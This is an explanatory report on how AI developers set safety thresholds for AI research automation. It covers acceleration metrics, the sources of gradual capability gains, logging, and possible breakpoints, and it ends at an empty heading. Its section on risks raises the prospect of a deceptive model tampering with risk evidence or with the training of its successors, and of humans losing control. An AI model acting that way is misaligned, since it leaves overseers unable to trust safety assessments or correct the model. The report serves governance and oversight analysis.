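# Thresholds for AI research automation when the gains arrive gradually

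## AI research automation and the thresholds set for it

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and engineering work that people did before. The companies that build the most capable AI models regard it as a possible route to catastrophe, in the same class as AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Several have published policies that set a threshold for research automation at which they would tighten their safeguards. Some set the threshold at the point where AI could replace their research staff, and others at the point where the pace of AI progress increases sharply.

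### The work and its automation

Most current AI systems are large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit data. Research on these systems runs in a loop. Researchers start with an idea, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of training data or a different way of rewarding good answers, and write the code to try it. They then run an experiment, which usually means training one small model with the change and one without it, on chips that are expensive and scarce. Finally, they analyse whether the change helped, whether the difference was larger than chance would explain, and whether it would hold at a much greater scale. Most ideas fail at one of these steps. The rest go into the next large training run, which engineers must keep going across thousands of chips for weeks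 or months.

AI can take over this loop piece by piece. A coding assistant that completes a researcher's lines automates a little of the programming. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a code editor to work through a long task, can write a whole experiment, run it, fix the errors and draft the analysis. With full automation, AI systems would also choose the ideas, and the loop would run without people.

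Developers are now somewhere between these ends. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. The first goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same month, is to build "an automated AI researcher" while finding ways to keep people in the loop. A month later, Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development), although AI was automating some components of the work.

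The two results come from different companies and also measure different things. OpenAI's figure counts work done, while Google's finding concerns how fast the whole process delivers. Agents can do a lot of work that nobody would have bothered with before, and even their most useful experiments have to wait for chips. So a large amount of automation does not by itself show that research has sped up a lot.

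### Why developers treat it as a severe risk

One worry is that if AI makes AI research faster, other dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats the company tracks, including chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems, develop "very quickly". Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* raises a similar but narrower concern, that automation could speed up the development of models with enhanced weapons or hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets an early milestone as well as a late one because defences take time to build, and OpenAI wants its large investments in safety research and security to be well advanced before it reaches the late one.

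The other part is oversight. OpenAI thinks a major acceleration could bring new capabilities and risks, including the loss of human control over the AI system itself, faster than its current practices can identify and contain them. Anthropic describes a more specific way this could happen. By the time AI does most of the research, it may also do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. A model with bad goals that is skilled at deception could then tamper with the evidence about itself or with the training of its successors. Anthropic therefore wants very high standards of evidence at that stage, including an explicit check on whether AI systems could have manipulated the key findings.

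Theft makes both problems worse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out that whoever steals the weights of a model that is good at AI research gets a means of building stronger models. The company's own caution would then no longer limit what is built with the model.

These arguments are about what could happen, and the policies support them more with reasoning than with measurement. The argument from speed also depends on defences not accelerating along with everything else, but OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

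### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of AI capability to safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Each company first works out how a model could contribute to a disaster. It then describes a threshold, the level of capability or acceleration that would call for stronger safeguards. It tests its models against that threshold and strengthens its safeguards if a model reaches it.

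Amazon's tests include automated benchmarks (standard sets of problems with a score), attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and studies that compare people working with and without the model. Google sets "alert thresholds" below the capability level of concern, to get a warning before a model reaches that level. It makes a full assessment of a new frontier model before the first outside release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

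For research automation, Google also accepts its own record of speeding up AI research as evidence. When testing for weapons or hacking risks, a company has to allow for outsiders who try harder than it did to get dangerous work out of the model. Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its internal results are a fair guide to what its models can do.

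Safeguards fall roughly into security, which protects a model's weights from theft, and measures that limit or monitor what the model does. Companies often refer to a security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which a higher level means protection against stronger attackers.

A 2026 case involving hacking, not research automation, shows how much can follow when a model crosses a threshold. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them into better-protected environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the workloads it monitored.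 On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

Companies usually report such judgments in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests and their results. A system card normally contains a per-model assessment, a judgment of whether that model, taken alone, meets a threshold. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models together, its riskier internal models, and the company's practices.

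### Terms for measuring progress

Thresholds that refer to the pace of progress need a way to measure it. One measure is effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods let researchers reach the same performance with less calculation.

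Anthropic works through an example in its policy. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because growth compounds, that takes a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by a stated baseline pace, so here it is 2. With effective compute as the measure, the general rule is:

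acceleration factor = log(growth this year) ÷ log(growth in a baseline year)

For instance, a year of 27-fold growth gives a factor of 1.5. A year of 18-fold growth gives a factor of only about 1.3, even though 18 is twice nine.

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. Researchers' effort is one of several inputs, so if each researcher gets twice as much done while the supply of chips stays the same, progress may speed up by much less than a factor of two.

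Effective compute leaves out much of what happens after the main training run. Developers can still improve a model at that stage through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), better prompting or tools. These improvements are called post-training gains, and some come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. The same model can do much more in a good scaffold than in a plain chat window. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and it tries to test with suitable scaffolds.

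A capability index measures AI progress by results. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so that models can be compared over time even as newer models reach the top of older tests. Anthropic states its threshold in terms of "AI aggregate capabilities", the kind of quantity an index is meant to measure.

### The current thresholds

The table summarizes the four developers' thresholds for research automation. If a company has two entries at the same level, meeting either is enough.

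| Developer and version | Threshold | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Replacement of staff |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Overall pace |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025), High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | One model's ability, judged by its help to staff |
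| OpenAI, 2, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | One model's ability |
| OpenAI, 2, Critical | A model brings about a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Overall pace, credited to one model |
| Google, 3.1 (April 2026), acceleration level 1 | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Overall pace, credited to one model |
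| Google, 3.1, automation level 1 | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Replacement of staff |
| Amazon | AI can replace human researchers and fully automate the making and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risk | Replacement of staff |

Anthropic's pace test is the most elaborate. The company compares the rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress has to be twice as fast as both, which is a high bar. The bar for the cause is fairly low, since Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or more chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also find it plausible that the trend would lead to still greater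 acceleration.

A forecast can be enough to meet the threshold, since the wording covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Anthropic relied on a forecast in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported this determination from a securities filing. The company changed the threshold's wording during the year, but it still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

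Once past the threshold, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, and systematically examine its models for bad tendencies. It also sets out stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, including security at about RAND's level 4. It does not promise to adopt these measures alone, because it thinks a developer that paused while others went ahead could leave the world less safe.

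OpenAI's Critical level requires a much greater acceleration than Anthropic's threshold. Progress in a fifth of the time is an acceleration factor of 5, compared with Anthropic's 2. OpenAI gives the example of the step from its model o1 to its model o3 taking four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The two factors are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI measures from 2024 and Anthropic from a pace without significant AI help, but the difference in baseline is unlikely to close a gap of that size. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at its High level, and at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic has no equivalent of the High level for research automation, although it writes that earlier and easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

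The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist, even though models already beat people at some narrow tasks, and that it never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The second objection is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's instruction to halt applies until it has specified those safeguards. The critique also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

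OpenAI may soon change this wording. In August 2026 it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, though in September it was still applying the existing Critical level for cybersecurity.

Google attaches no number to "substantially", so deciding whether AI has reached its acceleration level takes judgment. It recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for full automation. The recommendation for acceleration is lower because Google thinks acceleration comes from whole systems, which makes stolen weights somewhat less useful on their own. Google and Anthropic have similar tests for replacing staff, but Google requires the AI to cost about the same as the people, while Anthropic would count AI that cost several times as much. On cost alone, Anthropic's test would be met sooner. Google's wording may have changed since April, as its October report on Gemini 4 Argon covers research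 automation under the heading "Loss of Control", which version 3.1 does not use.

Amazon sets the highest threshold of the four. AI would have to take over the whole process, including deployment, and the resulting models would have to pose severe risk. If researchers worked three times as fast with AI but still chose the direction themselves, the AI would not meet the threshold. Amazon would not publicly release a model that met it until suitable safeguards were in place.

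All four policies require the company to decide, yes or no, whether it has crossed a threshold, and much of what it must do depends on the answer. But what it is measuring rises gradually. AI takes on a slightly larger share of the work with a new model, then a little more with a better scaffold or a change in how a team organises its day, and the pace of progress may go from 1.1 times the baseline to 1.2 and then 1.3.

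## How gains build up between and across model releases

A new model is the most visible reason for AI to take on more of a company's research. AI can also take on more when developers train existing models further, build better scaffolds and internal tools, use more computing power on each task or run more agents at once, and when staff learn what they can hand over. Developers usually make their main safety assessment around a release, but many of these other gains arrive at other times.

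### Seven sources of gains

| Source | Does a release mark its arrival? | Would a release-day assessment capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | For the public, yes; staff may have it earlier | Yes, as far as the tests reach |
| Post-training gains | Only if the developer ships them as a new model or version | Those made before the tests |
| Better scaffold | Rarely | Only if the testers use the same scaffold |
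| Internal tools | No | Only if the company also looks at how its staff work |
| More computing power per task | No | Up to the budget the testers allow |
| More agents in parallel | No | Mostly not, since benchmarks tend to test one agent at a time |
| Staff learning to delegate | No | No, because most of the learning comes later |

A company can start using a stronger model before releasing it. The charts in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) show two dates for its model Claude Mythos Preview, one for internal access and one for release.

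Post-training gains often reach users inside a new model, in which case a release-day assessment covers them. These gains can be large. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that these changes contributed to the speedup.

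An incident at Anthropic shows what a scaffold with access to internal systems can add. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option behind the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Without access to the cluster, the same model could only have suggested things for the engineer to try.

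Another of Anthropic's tools uses Claude to review every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the tool on past incidents on its chat site, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so automating some of the review can speed up research even if the model that writes the code stays the same.

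Computing power per task and the number of agents are budget decisions, and a company with spare chips can change either overnight. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured progress in closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which proposed and tested their own ideas and shared findings, closed 97%. They used 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Still, a company that wanted more of this research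 could start more such groups without waiting for a new model.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites OpenAI as saying that its agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months, or about 60% a month if the growth was steady. The increase probably reflects better models and more trust in them as well as more agents, so it does not measure the effect of any one of these.

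Delegation depends on people's habits, which can lag well behind what a model can do. In a study of real coding sessions, Anthropic notes that benchmarks suggest models can work alone for hours but don't show how many decisions people entrust to them. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff used Claude in 60% of their work, yet most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They were still developing intuitions about which tasks to hand over. As of late November 2026, there was still room for more delegation across the industry. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

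### Early estimates of gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many kinds of post-training gains on one scale. For each technique they asked how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score, and the technique raises that score. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique. Then:

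compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One of their examples is a scaffold called LATS, which has a model try several approaches to a problem, test the code, reflect on failures and continue from the most promising attempt. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so LATS helped GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS needed no extra training, but it used about 80 times as much compute per problem as a direct answer. Both the better scaffold and the extra compute contributed to the gain, and the comparison doesn't show how much came from each.

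"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. When a technique needed fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The survey also contains an example of small gains adding up. Researchers had added six techniques, one after another, to a version of AlphaCode, a model that solves programming problems. It solved 6.7% of the problems with none of the techniques and 12.2% with all six. The largest single gain was 3.8 percentage points, and three of the steps slightly lowered the score. Individually, several of these steps would be hard to tell from noise.

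Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains also applied only to a narrow kind of task. The multiples are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era, and developers have since trained models to do some of what prompting and scaffolds did then. But results on research benchmarks can still depend on the scaffold, which makes it difficult to compare tests with different setups, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

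Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", under which safeguards start below the capability level considered dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements. They did not know how large the combined gains could become, so it is hard to say how wide the buffer should be.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

*When AI builds itself* tracks several measures of AI's contribution over time. The simplest is Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges into its main codebase. That share rose from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, to above 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by people.

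When AI writes a large share of the code, the gain in productivity can be much smaller. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code.

Output per engineer has also risen. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic links the 2025 rise to Claude starting to run code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy, and the faster rise in 2026 to models working alone for longer. It also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

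In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Estimates differ on how much faster research would go if staff really were four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace through higher staff productivity would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that staff working about five times as fast would be enough, so a true fourfold gain would bring the company close to doubling its pace. AP (2026) reported that an outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic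 in October 2026* (2026), found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to the assessment.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds at tasks of different difficulty. On the most open-ended ones, where even the engineer is unsure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without needing corrections. The tasks are whatever staff bring, so the rate can change because the work changes. It may also rise because staff get better at explaining what they want.

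At every release, Anthropic tests the new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of the speed-up, which depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

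### Steps or a steady climb

It is hard to tell whether these curves jump at releases, partly because of when Anthropic takes the measurements. The company runs the training-code test only on new models, so the results will look like steps even if its tools improve every week. The chart of code per engineer has one bar per quarter, and new models came out so often in 2025 and 2026 that one bar mixes the effects of a release with those of other changes around the same time.

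The years before 2025 are more informative, because Claude 1, 2 and 3 all came out then and none of them visibly raised the amount of code per engineer. The rise began when Claude could run code, which takes a suitable scaffold as well as a capable model. Anthropic also reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. This evidence fits a gradual rise whose pace changed a few times better than a jump with each model, but being confident of that would require weekly figures.

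A newer index shows how a gradual change can look sudden. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking the share of AI research done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that AI led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous.

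Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records. Claude rated how far AI had automated each one, so the index relies on a model's judgment of its own work. The size of the jump also depends on where the line for "led" falls. More than 90% of the work was already at or above the next level down, where AI collaborates. If many tasks sit just under a line, a modest improvement can move a large share of them over it within months.

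### A model that stays the same for six months

A lot can change around a fixed model. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of staff time without AI: 40 to write code, 20 to run experiments, 20 to analyse the results, and 20 to choose the idea and judge the outcome. Suppose also that a company releases a model in January and leaves its weights unchanged through June.

| Month | What changes | Staff hours per project | Output per researcher (no AI = 1) |
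|---|---|---|---|
| January | Release; staff use the model as a coding assistant | 80 | 1.25 |
| February | A new scaffold lets it restart failed experiments | 70 | 1.43 |
| March | An internal tool lets it search past results | 62 | 1.61 |
| April | A bigger budget lets it make several attempts and keep the best | 56 | 1.79 |
| May | Researchers run several agents in parallel | 50 | 2.00 |
| June | Staff stop checking routine work line by line | 44 | 2.27 |

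After January, no single month adds more than 15%. Together the five changes raise output per researcher by 82%, compared with 25% from the release.

The pace of research rises by less. Suppose each project also spends 100 hours waiting for chips, and each researcher works on one project at a time. A project then takes 200 hours without AI, 180 in January and 144 in June. If AI progress is proportional to the number of finished projects, the acceleration factor rises from 1.11 in January to 1.39 in June.

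If the company reran its January tests in June with the January setup, it would get about the same scores. Unless its policy called for a new assessment after changes like these, its latest official finding would still be that the model saves researchers a fifth of their time.

In this example, output per researcher also could not rise above 5, even if AI took over everything else, because AI has not sped up the 20 hours of choosing and judging. The parts of a process that do not speed up limit how much the whole process can speed up, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

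AI may also be starting to help decide what to do next in research. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions because the researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model in November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 that had risen to 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

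### What a company would log

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for research automation, and several would pick up the changes in the example.

Software could record how researchers divide their time between doing the work themselves, instructing AI and reviewing what it produces. In the example, researchers would spend fewer hours coding each month. Such software raises privacy concerns, and it misses the thinking people do away from a screen.

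Compute records would show the bigger budget in April and the extra agents in May. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much compute goes to internal use of models, especially compared with customer use, since both would grow if the company were simply getting bigger. A more efficient model can hide the trend by doing the same work with less compute.

The June change concerns permission, so it might appear in a list of what AI may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and how much human approval each action needs. The list can be misleading if staff approve requests without reviewing them properly or if managers grant exceptions easily.

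Regular surveys are the cheapest option. Researchers can estimate how much faster AI makes each kind of task, and their answers would probably reflect the gains from all six months. But these estimates are subjective, and once AI has fully taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out.

Spending gives a broader view. Chan and colleagues define the capital share as:

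capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

It should rise as AI replaces labour, though it also rises when chips become more expensive or training runs get larger. The number of researchers is a less reliable sign than one might expect, because people can become more valuable while some steps still require them. A company might therefore hire more researchers until shortly before full automation.

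None of these logs shows directly whether AI progress has sped up. To measure this, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the yearly efficiency gains that count towards effective compute. If automation is producing better methods faster, these gains should be large and sustained. However, the metric does not identify the cause of the gains, some of which may come from better data or larger training runs.

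A company would collect most of this data itself and might understate automation to avoid government intervention, so Chan and colleagues want outside organisations to check the results. They also point out that many of the metrics lag, because they record automation that has already happened. If one step that still depends on people is holding up the rest, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while the metrics hardly moved.

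## Candidate breakpoints in the automation of AI research

Adding up small gains would matter less if the automation of AI research had a breakpoint, a point at which the process changes in kind or its speed changes sharply. Developers could then set their thresholds there. Without a breakpoint, every threshold is set by convention.

To be useful in a safety framework, a breakpoint must mark a change in the world, not only in how people describe it. A company must also be able to observe it when it happens, and it must come early enough to act on. None of the six main candidates is fully satisfactory. The point at which human review becomes the bottleneck comes closest, but progress slows then.

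| Candidate | Does the world change there? | Can a company see it happen? | Is it early enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Little | Only roughly | Yes |
| AI can replace the whole research staff at competitive cost | Somewhat, as hiring stops limiting research | Only by experiment, since the staff may stay | Barely |
| AI takes over the last human step | Yes | On paper | No |
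| Human review becomes the bottleneck | Yes, but progress slows | Yes, from the queue of unchecked work | Yes |
| AI can do tasks of a set length | No | Up to the length that tests can measure | Depends on the length |
| Progress sustains its own acceleration | Yes | Probably not at the time | Only with good estimates beforehand |

### Replacing an entry-level researcher

This breakpoint is easy to explain because people at a research company know roughly what a new colleague can do. OpenAI's High level is defined by a similar comparison to a mid-career engineer.

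However, AI does not pick up skills in the order that people do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes recent results from developers' system cards. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. The same model is therefore well above an entry-level researcher at some tasks and below one at others, so the date when AI reaches that level depends on which tasks a company tests.

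Research would also speed up only modestly. If entry-level staff do a quarter of the work and AI does that quarter 20 times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.3. A company could run thousands of copies of such an AI, but somebody would still have to direct them and check their work. This threshold could serve as an early warning, but it is set by convention.

### Replacing the whole staff at competitive cost

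Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI on its own can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could pass this point without any visible change. As they point out, it could still employ people because of regulation or because new practices spread slowly.

The date when AI meets the cost condition depends partly on the limit chosen. If the cost of a given piece of AI work halved every six months, it would take about 14 months to fall from Anthropic's limit (five times the cost of the staff) to Google's (roughly equal to the cost of the staff). Costs also fall at different times for different tasks. METR has proposed measuring the point at which AI agents become more expensive than people, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The Decoder notes that newer models are likely to shift it. For example, Anthropic says its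 Opus 5 matches its predecessor's performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average.

Full automation is a meaningful breakpoint because a company cannot easily hire ten times as many good researchers, but it can run ten times as many copies of a model if it has the chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect that soon after full automation it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers.

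The move from hiring to computing has already begun. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from about $150 in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This is one of the clearest jumps in the public data, but the pace of research may not have risen in proportion to spending.

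### Removing the last human step

Amdahl's law shows how a smooth process can look like a sudden one. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work, measured by the time people need for it, and does that share s times as fast. People do the rest at their old speed. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

| Share of the work AI does (f) | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
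|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 |

With s at 20, automating the first half of the work does not quite double the pace, while automating the last tenth raises the speed-up from 6.9 to 20. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work each year, the speed-up would be 3.0 at 70%, 4.2 at 80%, 6.9 at 90% and 20 at 100%. A company that tracked only the share of automated work would see the same increase every year.

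Yet the curve steepens smoothly, with no kink. Its slope is proportional to the square of the speed-up already reached, so each further bit of automation adds more than the one before. People looking back might agree that a takeoff had happened but be unable to say when it began.

The rise may also be less steep over time than it is against the share of tasks automated. The last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, and going from 90% to 99% could take as long as reaching 90%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a growth model where whether AI progress explodes depends on the weaker of two forces: efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more research, and the rate at which the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

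Removing the last human step would also change the process qualitatively, because no person in it could then notice a problem and stop. Scribner (2026) writes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that passing this point is not dangerous in itself, but that researchers fear the combination of rogue AI agents and a lack of human control. He also reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, though people still direct the experiments.

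A company would know when it formally removed the last human step, because it would have to decide to do so, but a manager who approves every proposal without reading it has already removed that step in practice. Either event comes too late to serve as a threshold, because research would already be much faster. In the example with s at 20, research is twice as fast once AI does 53% of the work and five times as fast at 84%.

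### Human review as the bottleneck

Suppose a team can check 100 code changes a week. As AI raises the number of proposed changes from 60 to 80 to 100, the number that go into use rises too. When AI proposes 200, the team still approves at most 100. Finished work therefore levels off abruptly once proposals pass 100 a week, and the company can see the queue of unchecked changes growing.

Some of this has already happened at Anthropic, where code is now written faster than it is reviewed. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that the company's developers must check AI-written code line by line because too often it does not work. Automated tests are a poor substitute for these checks. A March 2026 post in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark.

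Tightening safeguards when a review queue slows progress makes sense because the queue gives the company a reason to check less. If AI proposes 200 changes a week and the company lets AI approve the routine ones, finished work could double within days without a new model. The company can date this jump exactly because its own decision causes it.

The main weakness of this candidate is that it happens more than once. Each team and each kind of work has its own queue, and clearing one often moves the delay to the next step. Review is therefore more useful to monitor continuously than to treat as a single threshold.

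### A task-length mark

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to the *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that tracks research automation, the longest horizon grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in March 2026. METR found that the growth fitted an exponential trend, so no particular length stands out as a breakpoint.

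A critic of OpenAI's Critical level has nevertheless proposed that developers halt when the horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher, working without AI, needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The critic concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary, but argues that the important thing is to commit to something concrete in advance. Being concrete is an advantage over OpenAI's "superhuman" research scientist, which is undefined.

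The difficulty is measuring horizons this long. In May 2026 METR considered measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, some 20 times as long. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the critic assumes, it would grow from 12 hours to 330 in about 17 months, by August 2027. Before then METR or someone else would have to build a set of much longer tasks, and timing people on a two-month task could itself take two months.

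Even a perfect measurement of a model's capabilities would not establish how much research had sped up. A model that succeeds half the time on long, well-specified projects could speed up research a lot at a company with plenty of spare chips, and much less elsewhere.

### Progress that sustains its own acceleration

The strongest candidate comes from the economics of growth. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. If the speedup outweighs the added difficulty, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips. Otherwise, each burst of progress fades.

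Eth and Davidson express this balance as a single number, r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI has taken over all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much total effort, and a workforce twice the size supplies it. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

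- With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first took 12 months, the next two would take 24 and 48.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- With r = 2, each takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the next three would take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. In the equation, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. In reality some physical limit would end the process first.

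An r above 1 therefore means that progress in software alone keeps getting faster, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. Full automation could still do harm if r is below 1, because the arrival of a very large AI workforce would cause a burst of fast progress before it slowed down.

#### Evidence on the value of r

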